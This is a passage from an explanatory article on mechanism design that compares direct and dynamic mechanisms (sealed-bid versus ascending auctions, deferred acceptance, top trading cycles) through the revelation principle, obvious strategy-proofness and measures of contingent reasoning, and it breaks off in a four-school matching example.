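# The case for dynamic mechanisms over direct revelation: simplicity, privacy and transparency

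## Direct and dynamic mechanisms, and what the revelation principle leaves open

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about choosing rules for collective decisions when each participant knows something the others do not, such as what a painting is worth to them or which school they prefer. A mechanism is a set of such rules, specifying what participants may report and which outcome follows from the reports, such as who wins an auction and at what price, or which pupil gets which school. The designer chooses the rules, and the operator, such as an auctioneer or an admissions office, runs the process. The designer starts with a choice rule, a function from everyone's private information to an outcome, and looks for a mechanism that will carry it out even though participants report whatever suits them.

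In a direct mechanism, all participants report all their private information simultaneously and only once, as in a sealed-bid auction. In a dynamic mechanism, the operator asks questions in sequence, and later questions can depend on earlier answers, as when an auctioneer calls out rising prices. Theorists have worked mainly with direct mechanisms since the 1970s, because the revelation principle shows that they can reach every outcome other mechanisms can reach. More recent papers argue that asking in steps is often still better, for reasons outside the principle's scope. These papers assume that each participant's private information stays fixed throughout. A separate field, also called dynamic mechanism design, deals with information that changes over time, such as a firm's costs from one year to the next.

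### One item, three bidders

Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 60 and 40, and each knows only their own value. The designer wants the item to go to the bidder who values it most, at a price equal to the second-highest value. Under this choice rule, the bidder with value 90 should win and pay 60.

The direct mechanism for the rule is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) explained why everyone should bid their value. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins, but the price comes from someone else's bid. If the bidder who values the item at 90 lowers her bid to 70, she still wins and still pays 60. If she lowers it to 55, she loses the item and forgoes a gain of 30. If the bidder who values it at 60 raises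 his bid to 95, he wins but pays 90 and loses 30. So the bids are 90, 60 and 40, and the 90 bidder wins and pays 60.

The seller could instead hold an ascending auction, in which the price starts low and rises smoothly while each bidder decides at every moment whether to stay in or quit for good. The bidder with value 40 quits at 40 and the bidder with value 60 quits at 60. The auction then stops, and the remaining bidder gets the item for 60. The winner and price are the same as in the sealed auction, and would be for any other three values, because a sealed bid amounts to an instruction about when to quit. But the operator of the sealed auction learns all three values, 90, 60 and 40, while the operator of the ascending auction learns the two lower values and only that the winner was willing to pay more than 60.

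The rules also determine what participants can see along the way. Game theorists describe this with information sets, each of which groups the situations that a participant cannot tell apart when choosing. If exits from the ascending auction are public, the 90 bidder knows at a price of 50 that one rival has left. If the operator keeps exits secret, "one rival left" and "two rivals left" belong to the same information set, and she must make the same choice in both. A bidder in a sealed auction has a single information set, which contains everything the others might be doing.

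### Other auction and assignment rules

In the first-price auction, bidders again hand in sealed bids, but the winner pays their own bid. Bidding their full value guarantees a gain of zero, so bidders shade their bids below it, and how far they should go depends on what they expect of the others. Vickrey solved the simplest case, in which N bidders who care only about expected money gains draw their values from the same uniform distribution. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value. If the three values come from the range 0 to 100, the bids are 60, 40 and about 27, and the winner pays 60. This matches the second-price result by coincidence, but the average price over all possible draws is the same in both auctions.

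Running a mechanism over time does not by itself make it simple to play, as the descending or "Dutch" auction shows. This auction, long used to sell wholesale flowers in the Netherlands, starts at a price too high for anyone to accept and lowers it until somebody calls out and buys. Bidders learn nothing useful before the call that ends the auction, so each has to decide in advance what price to call out at. That takes the same guesswork as a first-price auction, and the bidder who values the item at 90 would again choose 60.

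Three further rules assign places or objects without money.

- Serial dictatorship: participants take turns in a fixed order, and each takes their favourite among whatever is left.
- Deferred acceptance: every applicant applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Acceptances become final only when nobody faces rejection any more. The resulting matching is stable: no one prefers a place that stands empty or that went to someone with lower priority, and no one would rather be unassigned.
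- Top trading cycles: each participant starts out owning an object and points to the owner of the object they like best. At least one closed loop of pointing must form. Everyone in a loop takes the object they pointed to and leaves, and the others start again. In school versions a high priority takes the place of ownership, and the result need not be stable.

All three sound like dynamic mechanisms because it is natural to explain them as a series of steps. In practice, many authorities run them as direct mechanisms. Families submit a ranked list, and a computer carries out the steps for them. The details can matter a great deal to the families. Shengwu Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that deferred acceptance makes truthful ranking safe for the side that proposes. It recounts that the American clearinghouse for junior doctors once used the version in which hospitals propose,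 but the organisers, in an honest mistake, assured applicants that truthful ranking was their best policy.

### The revelation principle

Honesty can be the best policy in several senses. A dominant strategy is a plan that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A choice rule is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully in its direct mechanism is a dominant strategy for everyone. In an ex-post equilibrium, truthful play is best for each participant whatever the others' private information, provided the others also play truthfully. Bayesian equilibrium is weaker still, requiring only that each participant's plan be best on average, given their beliefs about the others' values and assuming the others follow their own plans. Bidding two thirds of one's value in the first-price auction is a Bayesian equilibrium.

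In a direct mechanism where participants' preferences depend only on their own information, truth-telling is a dominant strategy exactly when it is an ex-post equilibrium, because any report a rival can send is one that some honest rival would have sent. This equivalence can fail when participants move in sequence. *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms* (Wang and Zheng, 2025) illustrates this with a second-price auction in which one bidder sees the other's bid before replying. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 90, and her rival plans to bid 100 if he sees exactly 90 and zero otherwise. She loses if she bids 90, but wins and pays nothing if she bids 89. Truthful bidding is therefore not dominant, although it is still an ex-post equilibrium, since an honest rival would bid his own value whatever she bid.

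Dominant strategies are the most attractive standard and the hardest to meet. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Allan Gibbard (1973) proved that no significant voting system that excludes chance can guarantee every voter a dominant strategy. The result does not apply to auctions because bidders' preferences are restricted. A bidder cares about the item and the money, and always prefers to pay less. Gibbard's paper also contained the first version of the revelation principle, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) in its background paper to that year's economics prize. Several researchers then independently extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium, and Roger Myerson, one of the 2007 laureates, gave it its most general form.

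In Gibbard's setting, the revelation principle is that if a mechanism of any form implements a choice rule in dominant strategies, then truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism for that rule. The Bayesian version is the same, with equilibrium in place of dominant strategies.

The proof takes a few lines. Write θᵢ for participant i's private information and sᵢ(θᵢ) for the complete plan that i would follow in the original mechanism, including replies to anything that might come up along the way. Write g for the function that turns everyone's plans into an outcome. The choice rule that this mechanism carries out is then

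f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

The direct mechanism asks everyone for θᵢ, and the operator works out the right-hand side. If participant i could gain by reporting a false θᵢ′ for some set of reports by the others, then i could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing sᵢ(θᵢ′) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ) against the others' corresponding plans. That is impossible because sᵢ(θᵢ) was dominant. The Bayesian version uses the same argument, averaged over the others' private information. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, summed up the step by observing that anyone who could gain by lying to the seller could have gained in the original mechanism by "lying to himself".

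The construction turns the ascending auction into the second-price auction. The bidders report 90, 60 and 40, and the operator simulates the rising price, dropping each bidder when it reaches the value they reported. The construction turns the first-price auction into a less familiar mechanism, in which a bidder reports 90 and the operator multiplies that by two thirds and submits a bid of 60. Understating her value as 75 would only get her a bid of 50, which she could have made herself in the original auction.

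The revelation principle made Myerson's search for the most profitable auction manageable. A seller could choose among games of any size or complexity, and the principle reduces the search to functions that satisfy a short list of constraints. But it preserves dominance only when a dynamic mechanism is converted into a direct one, which removes opportunities for rivals to react. Splitting a direct mechanism into steps adds such opportunities, so a dominant strategy may stop being dominant, as it did for the 90 bidder who had to go first.

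### What drops out of the comparison

The revelation principle compares mechanisms only by their equilibrium outcomes. That was enough for its original purpose, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes as finding the best direct mechanism and then translating it back into a more realistic one. Li similarly notes that early theorists treated mechanisms as metaphors for markets and bargaining, so it hardly mattered whether anyone understood the abstract version. Once economists began to write the rules for spectrum auctions and school admissions, people had to play the mechanism itself, and several difficulties left out of the proof began to matter.

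One thing the revelation principle leaves open is how hard it is to find the best strategy. The proof assumes that participants find the right plan in either mechanism, however hard it is to see. Participants who can't find it themselves have to take the designer's word for it. Besides the doctors' clearinghouse, Li cites Google, which wrongly advertised its early internet advertising auctions as giving bidders no reason to bid less than an ad was worth to them.

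Reporting preferences can also be burdensome. The 90 bidder has to report only one number, but a bidder who may want any combination of 20 different items has 1,048,575 possible packages to value. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, list earlier critics of the revelation principle who raised this problem, including Conitzer and Sandholm, who studied sequential mechanisms as a way to reduce communication.

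A direct mechanism leaves the operator holding everyone's complete private information, and the proof of the revelation principle doesn't account for any harm from this. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) points out that the principle may not hold if the designer is allowed to collect only a limited amount of information.

Finally, the proof hands the whole calculation to the operator and takes for granted that the operator will do it as announced.

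The revelation principle has other gaps, but they matter less to the choice between direct and dynamic mechanisms. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, warned that the direct mechanism may have equilibria besides the truthful one, with outcomes the designer did not want. In the second-price auction, if nobody's value exceeds 100, the bidder with value 60 can bid 100 while the other two bid zero. He wins and pays nothing, and neither rival can profit by outbidding him. The ascending auction has a similar equilibrium, in which he plans to stay in until 100 and the others quit at once, so the example favours neither format. The principle can also fail when people do not maximise expected utility, as *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) shows for a model in which they distort probabilities.

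Doubts about the operator date back to the start of the modern theory of the second-price auction. Vickrey noticed that this format protects bidders from a dishonest seller less well than the first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. After opening the envelopes, a seller can add a false bid of 89, so that the 90 bidder pays 89 instead of 60. Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy third party receive and certify all bids before the seller sees any, and to show the winner the second-best bid. He was less sure what to do about a corrupt agent selling on someone else's behalf. The agent and the top bidder could pay the runner-up to keep quiet and set the price at the third-highest bid, which here would cost the seller 20. He wrote that this would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it.

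Almost thirty years later, sealed second-price auctions were still rare, though Li notes that stamp dealers had used them as early as 1893. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, attribute this partly to fear of cheating, but more to bidders' reluctance to bid their true values. A truthful bid reveals information that others can use after the auction. If a firm bids 90 for a contract and wins it at 60, it reveals that it stands to gain 30, and suppliers or unions who learn this can ask for a share. In an ascending auction, the firm could win at 60 without revealing that it would have paid up to 90.

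Wang and Zheng group the advantages that recent literature claims for dynamic mechanisms into three categories. For strategic simplicity, they cite Li (2017), Pycia and Troyan (2023), Bó and Hakimov (2024), Nagel and Saitto (2025) and Chew and Wang (2026). Li introduced obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than dominance. The ascending auction meets this standard, but the sealed second-price auction does not. For privacy, they cite Liu and Bagh (2020) and Haupt and Hitzig (2025), whose notion of contextual privacy concerns whether the operator learns more than it needs to determine the outcome. For credibility or transparency, they cite Akbarpour and Li (2020), who ask when an auctioneer can profit from undetected cheating, as well as Hakimov and Raghavan (2025) and Möller (2026).

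## The argument that step-by-step choices are easier to get right

In theory, the sealed second-price auction and the ascending auction pose the same problem. Li's 2024 survey notes that Vickrey used this equivalence to argue for truthful sealed bids, since the right choice is plain when the price rises step by step. A bidder who doesn't know that the formats are equivalent has to work out the right bid some other way. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) explains precisely why the right choice is harder to find in the sealed auction.

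### Comparing the worst case with the best case

Ordinary dominance compares two plans separately for each thing the others might do. Li's stricter standard compares the whole range of results from one plan with the whole range from the other. Take a participant i with private information θᵢ, a plan Sᵢ and an alternative plan Sᵢ′. An earliest point of departure is an information set that i could reach under either plan, and at which the two plans prescribe different actions for the first time. The plan Sᵢ is obviously dominant if, for every alternative Sᵢ′ and every earliest point of departure I,

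sup uᵢ(h, Sᵢ′, S₋ᵢ, d, θᵢ) ≤ inf uᵢ(h, Sᵢ, S₋ᵢ, d, θᵢ).

Here uᵢ is i's payoff, h is the actual situation within I, S₋ᵢ is the others' plans and d is the result of any random draws. The left side is the best payoff i could get after departing from the plan, and the right side is the worst i could get after sticking to it. Because h, S₋ᵢ and d vary independently on the two sides, the best and worst cases may involve different behaviour by the others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant plan, whatever their private information.

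Suppose the price in the ascending auction stands at 30, and the bidder with value 60 is deciding whether to quit. If he stays in until 60, he either wins at a price between 30 and 60 or leaves with nothing, so his worst result is zero. If he quits now, he gets zero for certain. The worst result of staying is as good as the best result of quitting, and he can see this without thinking about his rivals. Once the price passes 60, quitting is at least as good as staying, because quitting gives him zero and staying can only bring him zero or a loss.

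In the sealed auction he has a single information set, and every other bid departs from 60 there. If he bids 60, the worst result is that he loses and gets zero. If he bids 70, the best result is that both rivals bid zero and he wins the item for nothing, a gain of 60. Truthful bidding is therefore not obviously dominant. The gain of 60 is no reason to bid 70, since a bid of 60 would also have won the item for nothing. But to see that, he has to use contingent reasoning, which means holding the rivals' bids fixed while he compares his own two bids, then doing the same for every other pair of rival bids.

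An obviously dominant plan is also dominant in the ordinary sense. Li also proved that no coalition in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can make all its members strictly better off by departing from truthful play together, provided they cannot pay each other outside the mechanism. If the first member to depart ends up strictly better off, then at that point one possible result of departing was better than one possible result of truthful play, so her truthful plan was not obviously dominant.

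The revelation principle does not extend to obvious strategy-proofness. Converting the ascending auction into a sealed one preserves the outcomes, but it merges all the decisions about staying and quitting into one information set, from which many more results are possible. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, showed that an obviously strategy-proof mechanism remains so if everyone can see every earlier move, because a participant who knows more faces a narrower range of results. Letting rivals react to what they see can undermine ordinary dominance. It does not undermine obvious dominance, which already allows for rivals behaving differently after a truthful choice than after a departure from it.

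Li identified all the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for a large family of problems in which money can change hands and each participant has two possible outcomes, such as getting an item or not, or selling what they have or keeping it. Each of these mechanisms is essentially what Li calls a personal-clock auction. Each participant chooses repeatedly between a sure result, such as leaving with nothing, and a tentative alternative whose price can only get worse for them. Different participants may face different prices, and one person's price may depend on what the others have done. The ascending auction is one example, and a procurement auction in which the price offered to suppliers falls is another. Li reports that the ascending auction is the only one that also sells to a bidder with the highest value and charges only the winner.

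### Deciding from a partial description of the rules

Li's first theorem makes the link to contingent reasoning precise. Suppose a participant knows which questions he might face, which answers he may give and which results could follow each series of answers, but not how the result depends on what the others do. He can't tell apart two mechanisms that match on everything he knows, even if they work quite differently.

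Li gives the example of a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. To a single bidder it looks like a second-price auction, because in both he submits a bid and then either wins and pays no more than his bid or loses and pays nothing. But truthful bidding is not dominant in the third-price auction. Against bids of 90 and 40, a bidder with value 60 would lose if he bid 60, but if he bid 95 he would win, pay 40 and gain 20. If he can't tell which auction he is in, he can't know that bidding 60 is safe.

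Li's theorem is that a plan is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant, in the ordinary sense, in every mechanism that looks identical to the participant. If a plan is not obviously dominant, then at some point the best result of departing from it is better than the worst result of sticking to it. Li constructs another mechanism that looks the same to the participant, but in which the others' behaviour can lead to that worst result if he sticks to the plan and to that best result if he departs, so the plan is not dominant there. Conversely, if departing gives a better result than sticking to the plan in some mechanism that looks identical, both results must also be possible in the original mechanism, so the plan is not obviously dominant in the original.

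The theorem matters in practice when the full rules are too complicated for anyone to follow. In the American radio spectrum auction completed in 2017, the Federal Communications Commission used a reverse auction to pay television stations to give up their broadcast rights. The commission had to ensure that the stations left on the air would not interfere with each other. Li describes this as a colouring problem on a network with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million connections, which only specialised algorithms could handle. Few stations had the computing power to check those algorithms, but each knew that it would receive a series of falling offers and that it could refuse at any point and keep its rights. That was enough to see that it should accept offers above the value of staying on the air and refuse the first one below it.

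The definition also roughly matches what people find difficult. Li's laboratory subjects played the dominant strategy more often in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones, although *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) attributes part of the gap to something other than obvious dominance.

### Why simplicity and trust go together

Li's second theorem is about an operator that can bind itself to a participant only through promises whose breach that participant could detect. Li calls these promises bilateral commitments. The operator contacts participants privately, one at a time, with a question and a list of permitted answers. After each reply, it either asks somebody another question or announces the outcome. Bilateral commitments support a choice rule if truthful answers lead to the outcomes the rule prescribes and are best for each participant, whatever the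 others answer and whatever the operator does within its promise to that participant. The theorem is that bilateral commitments can support a choice rule exactly when some obviously strategy-proof mechanism carries it out.

In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder can verify only that he pays no more than his bid if he wins and pays nothing if he loses. Both remain true if the operator always adds a false bid just below the highest real one, the trick Vickrey warned about. But the auction then works like a first-price auction, and the bidder would do better to bid less than his value. Whether he should bid truthfully therefore depends on conduct he cannot observe.

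In an ascending auction, the auctioneer promises that a bidder may leave at any time and pay nothing, and that while he stays, he will either win at the current price or face a higher one. The bidder can check this promise as the auction goes along. If he values the item at 60, he can do no better than stay while the price is below 60 and quit once it passes 60, even if the auctioneer has invented every rival.

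The proof uses the first theorem. When an operator makes a promise whose breach a participant can detect, he is in effect promising to run one of the mechanisms that look identical to that participant. Truthful play must then be best in all of them, which is what obvious dominance requires. So the bidder can choose to play truthfully without working out how others' actions affect the result or trusting the operator about those actions. He can still overpay, however, because an auctioneer can invent a rival to raise the price that the winner pays.

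### How far ahead a participant must look

Pycia and Troyan object that Li's standard still counts some complex games as simple. Their most striking example is chess. If White can always force a win, White's winning plan is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no departure can lead to anything better. Li assumes that participants may be unable to reason about opponents but can plan all their own future moves without error.

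The same difficulty can arise when a mechanism assigns objects without money. Pycia and Troyan proved that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism in such settings is equivalent to a "millipede game". At each turn, a participant can take something for certain and leave (called "clinching"), and may also be able to pass and wait for a better offer. Serial dictatorship is the simplest example, because nobody ever passes.

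In other millipede games, the right choice is much harder to recognize. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, two participants divide up 100 objects. The first to move likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and she is offered object 1 first. She should pass, because the rules ensure that she won't end up with anything she likes less than object 1. But she may not be able to take object 100 or go back to object 1 until much later in the game. Although passing is obviously dominant by Li's definition, she has to reason backwards from distant moves to see that it is safe.

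Pycia and Troyan therefore limit how many of their own moves participants can plan. At each turn, a participant chooses an action and plans her next k moves, and she can make a new plan at her next turn. Her plan passes if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any other action she could take now. The worst result allows for anything that might happen after the planned moves, including her own mistakes. With no limit on k, this test is obvious strategy-proofness. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism one-step simple if it passes with k = 1, and strongly obviously strategy-proof if it passes with k = 0. The test is stricter for lower k, so a mechanism that passes with one value of k also passes with any higher value.

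| Standard | Own moves the participant plans | A mechanism that meets it | A mechanism that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious strategy-proofness | All of them | The 100-object game | Sealed second-price auction |
| One-step simplicity | This one and the next | Ascending auction | The 100-object game |
| Strong obvious strategy-proofness | Only this one | Posted price | Ascending auction |

The bidder with value 60 shows how the ascending auction falls between the two stricter standards. Suppose the price is 30 and he can't plan beyond his current move. If he stays, he might in the worst case carry on too long and win at 80, a loss of 20. Quitting gives him zero, so staying fails the test. Quitting also fails, because staying might win him the item at 30, a gain of 30.

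Suppose instead that he can plan one move ahead. He can stay at 30 and plan to quit at his next turn. The worst result of this plan is zero, the same as quitting at once. If the price is still below 60 at his next turn, he makes the same plan again and stays. He doesn't carry out the plan until the price has passed 60, but each time he can see from it that staying is safe.

If the seller instead offers him the item at a fixed price of 50, he doesn't need a plan. He gains 10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. In a strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism, each participant has essentially at most one move that affects their own result, so the mechanism also suits people who expect to make mistakes later or change their minds. Pycia and Troyan suggest that this helps explain why posted prices are so common.

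Simplicity of this kind can keep an item from the bidder who values it most. If the seller makes the offer to the bidder with value 60 before the one with value 90, the bidder with value 60 gets the item. Pycia and Troyan note that no strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reliably allocate an item to whoever values it most when there are at least two participants who might each have any of three or more values. The intermediate standard, one-step simplicity, rules out nothing further in Li's family of in-or-out problems, because every personal-clock auction already meets it. Pycia and Troyan's objection therefore has little force against ascending auctions. It matters mainly for assigning objects without money, where one-step simplicity rules out games like the one with 100 objects and each further step of foresight can make new choice rules possible.

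### Choice rules that no sequence of questions makes obvious

For many well-known choice rules, no mechanism meets even the weakest of these standards. Li proved that no mechanism makes top trading cycles obviously strategy-proof when there are three or more traders. The proof can use traders a, b and c, who own objects A, B and C. Each likes their own object least, so each has only two possible rankings, depending on which of the other two objects comes first. It is enough to show that no mechanism works for these preferences, because a mechanism that works for all preferences must also work for these.

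Some trader must be the first to make a real choice. Suppose it is trader a, who likes B best and C second. If she answers truthfully, b and c might want each other's objects and trade, leaving her with A, her least favourite. If she claims to prefer C, c might want A and trade with her, so she would get C. Her worst outcome from telling the truth is worse than her best outcome from lying, so her truthful answer is not obviously dominant. The same argument applies to b and c. So no trader can go first, and a mechanism in which nobody makes a real choice cannot carry out the rule.

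When priorities replace ownership, whether an obviously strategy-proof version is possible depends on the pattern of priorities. Peter Troyan looked for patterns that allow one, and his condition excludes any pattern containing what *Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles* (2022) calls a weak cycle: three participants and three objects, where each participant has priority over the other two at a different object. Li's three traders form a weak cycle, since each has first claim to their own object.

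Pycia and Troyan report that Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski (2018) proved that stable mechanisms, such as deferred acceptance, are not obviously strategy-proof except in very restrictive environments. The problem does not arise when all schools rank the applicants in the same order, because deferred acceptance then gives the same result as serial dictatorship, and applicants can choose in turn. An example shows what goes wrong when the schools' priorities differ. Three schools have one place each. School X gives priority to applicants in the order 1, 2, 3, Y in the order 2, 3, 1, and Z in the order 3, 1, 2. Each applicant has one of two rankings of the schools.

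| Applicant | One possible ranking | The other possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| 2 | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |
| 3 | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

Suppose applicant 1 is the first to make a real choice and her true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she answers truthfully and applicant 3 also puts Y first, school Y takes applicant 3 and applicant 1 ends up at X, her second choice. Now suppose she instead reports Z, Y, X, and both others put X first. School X keeps applicant 2 and rejects applicant 3, who applies to Z and displaces applicant 1. Applicant 1 then applies to Y, her true favourite, and gets in. The worst result of telling the truth, her second choice, is therefore worse for her than the best result of lying, her first choice. The example is symmetric, so applicants 2 and 3 cannot go first either.

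In any given situation, the lie doesn't help applicant 1. Against the same two opponents, the truth would also have got her into Y. But whatever the order of questions, the first applicant still has to work that out.

Even a simple majority vote is not obviously strategy-proof. A voter who prefers candidate A might vote for A and see B win, or vote for B and see A win. With three or more voters, both results are still possible when the first voter decides. Pycia and Troyan found that if there are more than two candidates and voters may have any strict ranking of them, only two kinds of mechanism are obviously strategy-proof. In one, the first voter to move chooses the outcome alone. In the other, only two candidates can win, and each voter in turn may impose a result or, in some cases, pass the decision on.

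### Counting how much contingent reasoning remains

These results leave a wide gap between mechanisms that require no contingent reasoning and those that may require a great deal. Chew and Wang (2022), in *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle*, fill this gap by allowing participants a limited amount of contingent reasoning. They also found that the ascending auction, the standard example of an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, has this property only under some tie-breaking rules. In Li's experiment, nobody won if the last bidders quit simultaneously. More commonly, the seller picks one of them at random, and the auction is then no longer obviously strategy-proof.

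Suppose the price is 50 and the remaining bidders decide simultaneously whether to stay. If the bidder with value 60 quits and all the others quit too, he may win the tie-breaking draw, pay 50 and gain 10. If he stays until 60, he may gain nothing. The best result of quitting is now better than the worst result of staying.

He can resolve the difficulty by asking whether all the others will quit at 50. If they will, he wins for certain by staying and gains 10, the most he could get by quitting. If they won't, quitting gives him zero, and staying can't do worse. He should stay in either case. Chew and Wang base this on the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage's example was a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys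 without waiting for the result.

In the general version, a participant may divide everything that could happen into k separate events. Truthful play passes if, for each departure from it, there is a division where, within every event, the worst result of truthful play is at least as good as the best result of departing. When k = 1, this is Li's standard. The ascending auction with random tie-breaking requires k = 2.

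The sealed second-price auction needs far more events. Suppose bids are whole numbers and the bidder with value 60 compares bidding 60 with bidding 70. Whenever the highest rival bid r is below 60, both bids win and gain 60 − r. If he puts r = 10 and r = 20 into one event, the worst result of bidding 60 is a gain of 40 and the best result of bidding 70 is a gain of 50, so the comparison doesn't show that bidding 60 is at least as good. Each value of r from 0 to 59 therefore needs its own event. All values from 60 up fit into one more event, for a total of 61, because there a bid of 60 gives him zero and a bid of 70 gives him zero or a loss.

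In a majority vote between A and B, a voter who prefers A has to consider only two cases. If B will win without her vote, her vote makes no difference. Otherwise, voting for A ensures that A wins.

Chew and Wang acknowledge that their approach may seem surprising, because people's failure to reason case by case was the reason for wanting simpler mechanisms in the first place. They point to a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa in which dividing the decision into two events in this way reduced mistakes. This supports using small values of k when somebody points out the right question, but it is weaker evidence that participants would think of the question themselves.

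Chew and Wang (2026) applied the same idea to top trading cycles. In their version, which Wang and Zheng describe, each round has up to three stages.

1. Renunciation: the operator asks owners in turn whether their favourite remaining object is one of their own. As soon as somebody says yes, that owner takes it and leaves, and a new round begins.
2. Designation: if everyone says no, each owner in turn names the person who holds their favourite object, until the choices form a closed loop.
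3. Assertion: the members of the loop each pick an object from the holdings of the person they named, and then leave.

If an owner's named partner is still there in the next round, the owner keeps that partner. If an object that a participant might have wanted goes to someone else, the operator resets the options and asks again. Participants see only their own options and never learn whom the others have named in the current round.

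In Li's example with three traders, everyone gives up their own object, and trader a must then name b or c. She can consider two events. If b and c want each other's objects, she keeps A whatever she says. If they don't, she will get the object of whichever trader she names, either directly or through a loop of all three, so she should name b because she prefers B. These two events are enough for her to work out her best choice, though Li proved that considering only one is not enough in this case. Wang and Zheng extended the three-stage procedure to a broader class of rules, in which participants inherit objects from those who leave, and proved that truthful answers remain dominant.

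*A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, forthcoming) ranks all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning participants need to recognise their dominant strategies. The ranking agrees with obvious and strong obvious strategy-proofness wherever those standards separate two mechanisms, and it also ranks the many mechanisms that fail both. Designers can use it to trade some simplicity for other aims. It also provides new comparisons between mechanisms that produce stable matchings.

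Nagel and Saitto consider the extension of the second-price auction to several identical units, in which winners pay for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. They find that the simplest way to carry out this rule is an ascending auction that Lawrence Ausubel designed in 2004. As the price rises, a bidder secures a unit whenever the rivals' remaining demand is too small to use up the supply.

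A small game illustrates the most complex end of their ranking. Two players each pick 0, 1 or 2, and each receives their own number plus three times the other's.

| Own number | Other picks 0 | Other picks 1 | Other picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Picking 2 is dominant, since it gives the highest payoff in every column. But its worst payoff is 2, while picking 1 could bring as much as 7. The payoffs still overlap if the player groups any two columns together. If the other player's number might be 0 or 1, for instance, picking 2 could yield as little as 2 and picking 1 as much as 4. In Chew and Wang's terms, a player has to consider all three columns separately. Zhang reports that games of this form are maximally complex by Nagel and Saitto's measure, and that no other strategy-proof game with the same outcomes is obviously strategy-proof.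 Yet the game seems easy, because raising one's own number by one always adds one to the payoff.

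## The argument that participants have less to report

Measures of strategic simplicity assume that participants know what they want. They capture how hard it is to see that truthful reporting is the best strategy, but reporting truthfully can itself be hard. *The Iterative Deferred Acceptance Mechanism* (Bó and Hakimov, 2018) reports that applicants to Brazil's public universities could choose among 25,686 options in January 2016. If the government had used deferred acceptance and asked for complete rankings, truthful ranking would have been a dominant strategy, but no applicant could have ranked that many options.

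The burden of reporting is separate from the burden of strategic reasoning. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction reports only one number but has to do a good deal of reasoning, while an applicant who fully trusts that honesty is safe may still have thousands of courses to rank. In practice, though, the burden of reporting can create a need for strategic reasoning, because authorities often limit how many options applicants may list. Bó and Hakimov cite Haeringer and Klijn, who showed that truthful ranking is then no longer a dominant strategy. An applicant who may list only three courses has to decide whether to use a place on one that will probably reject her.

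### Picking one option at a time

A dynamic mechanism can ask applicants only for the parts of their rankings that turn out to matter. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) describes a family of such mechanisms.

1. Each participant receives a menu of objects and picks one.
2. The operator works out whether each participant might still get her pick, given what everyone has picked so far. If she might, she waits.
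3. If she can't, she gets a new menu and picks again. The new menu contains only objects from her previous menu, without the one she has just lost.
4. When nobody has to pick again, all participants receive the last object they picked.

In the standard version, each menu contains exactly the objects the participant could still get. When the choice rule is deferred acceptance, this version is called iterative deferred acceptance. A student's menu lists the schools that have a free place or would reject a student they are holding to make room for her.

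A pick-an-object mechanism cannot carry out every choice rule, because the operator can ask a participant for more information only after she loses her current pick. Suppose there are four objects, and the rule gives Ann her favourite and Bob whichever he prefers of the two that Ann likes least. The rule is strategy-proof, but Ann keeps her favourite once she has picked it, so the operator never learns which two she likes least. Bó and Hakimov considered rules that never give anyone an object they would rather go without. They proved that a pick-an-object mechanism can carry out such a rule exactly when, if the current picks are not the final outcome, what participants have revealed by picking rules out at least one of those picks. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both meet this condition. If the rule is also strategy-proof, picking one's favourite from every menu is an ex-post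 equilibrium.

Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), in *Menu mechanisms*, study a broader family. Participants again choose from menus of things they might receive, but they need not end up with their last choice, or with anything they chose. The operator can therefore ask Ann for her second favourite without taking away her first, and the two remaining objects are the ones she likes least. Mackenzie and Zhou compare the private version, in which nobody sees the others' choices, to an app that occasionally notifies users that they must choose from a menu. (Other economists use the word differently. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), an applicant's menu is the set of institutions from which she is sure to get her favourite, given the others' reports.)

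### Counting comparisons in a small market

A market with four applicants and four schools shows how much these mechanisms can save. Each school has one place, and every applicant prefers any school to none. The schools give priority in these orders:

| School | Priority order |
|---|---|
| W | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| X | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Y | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Z | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

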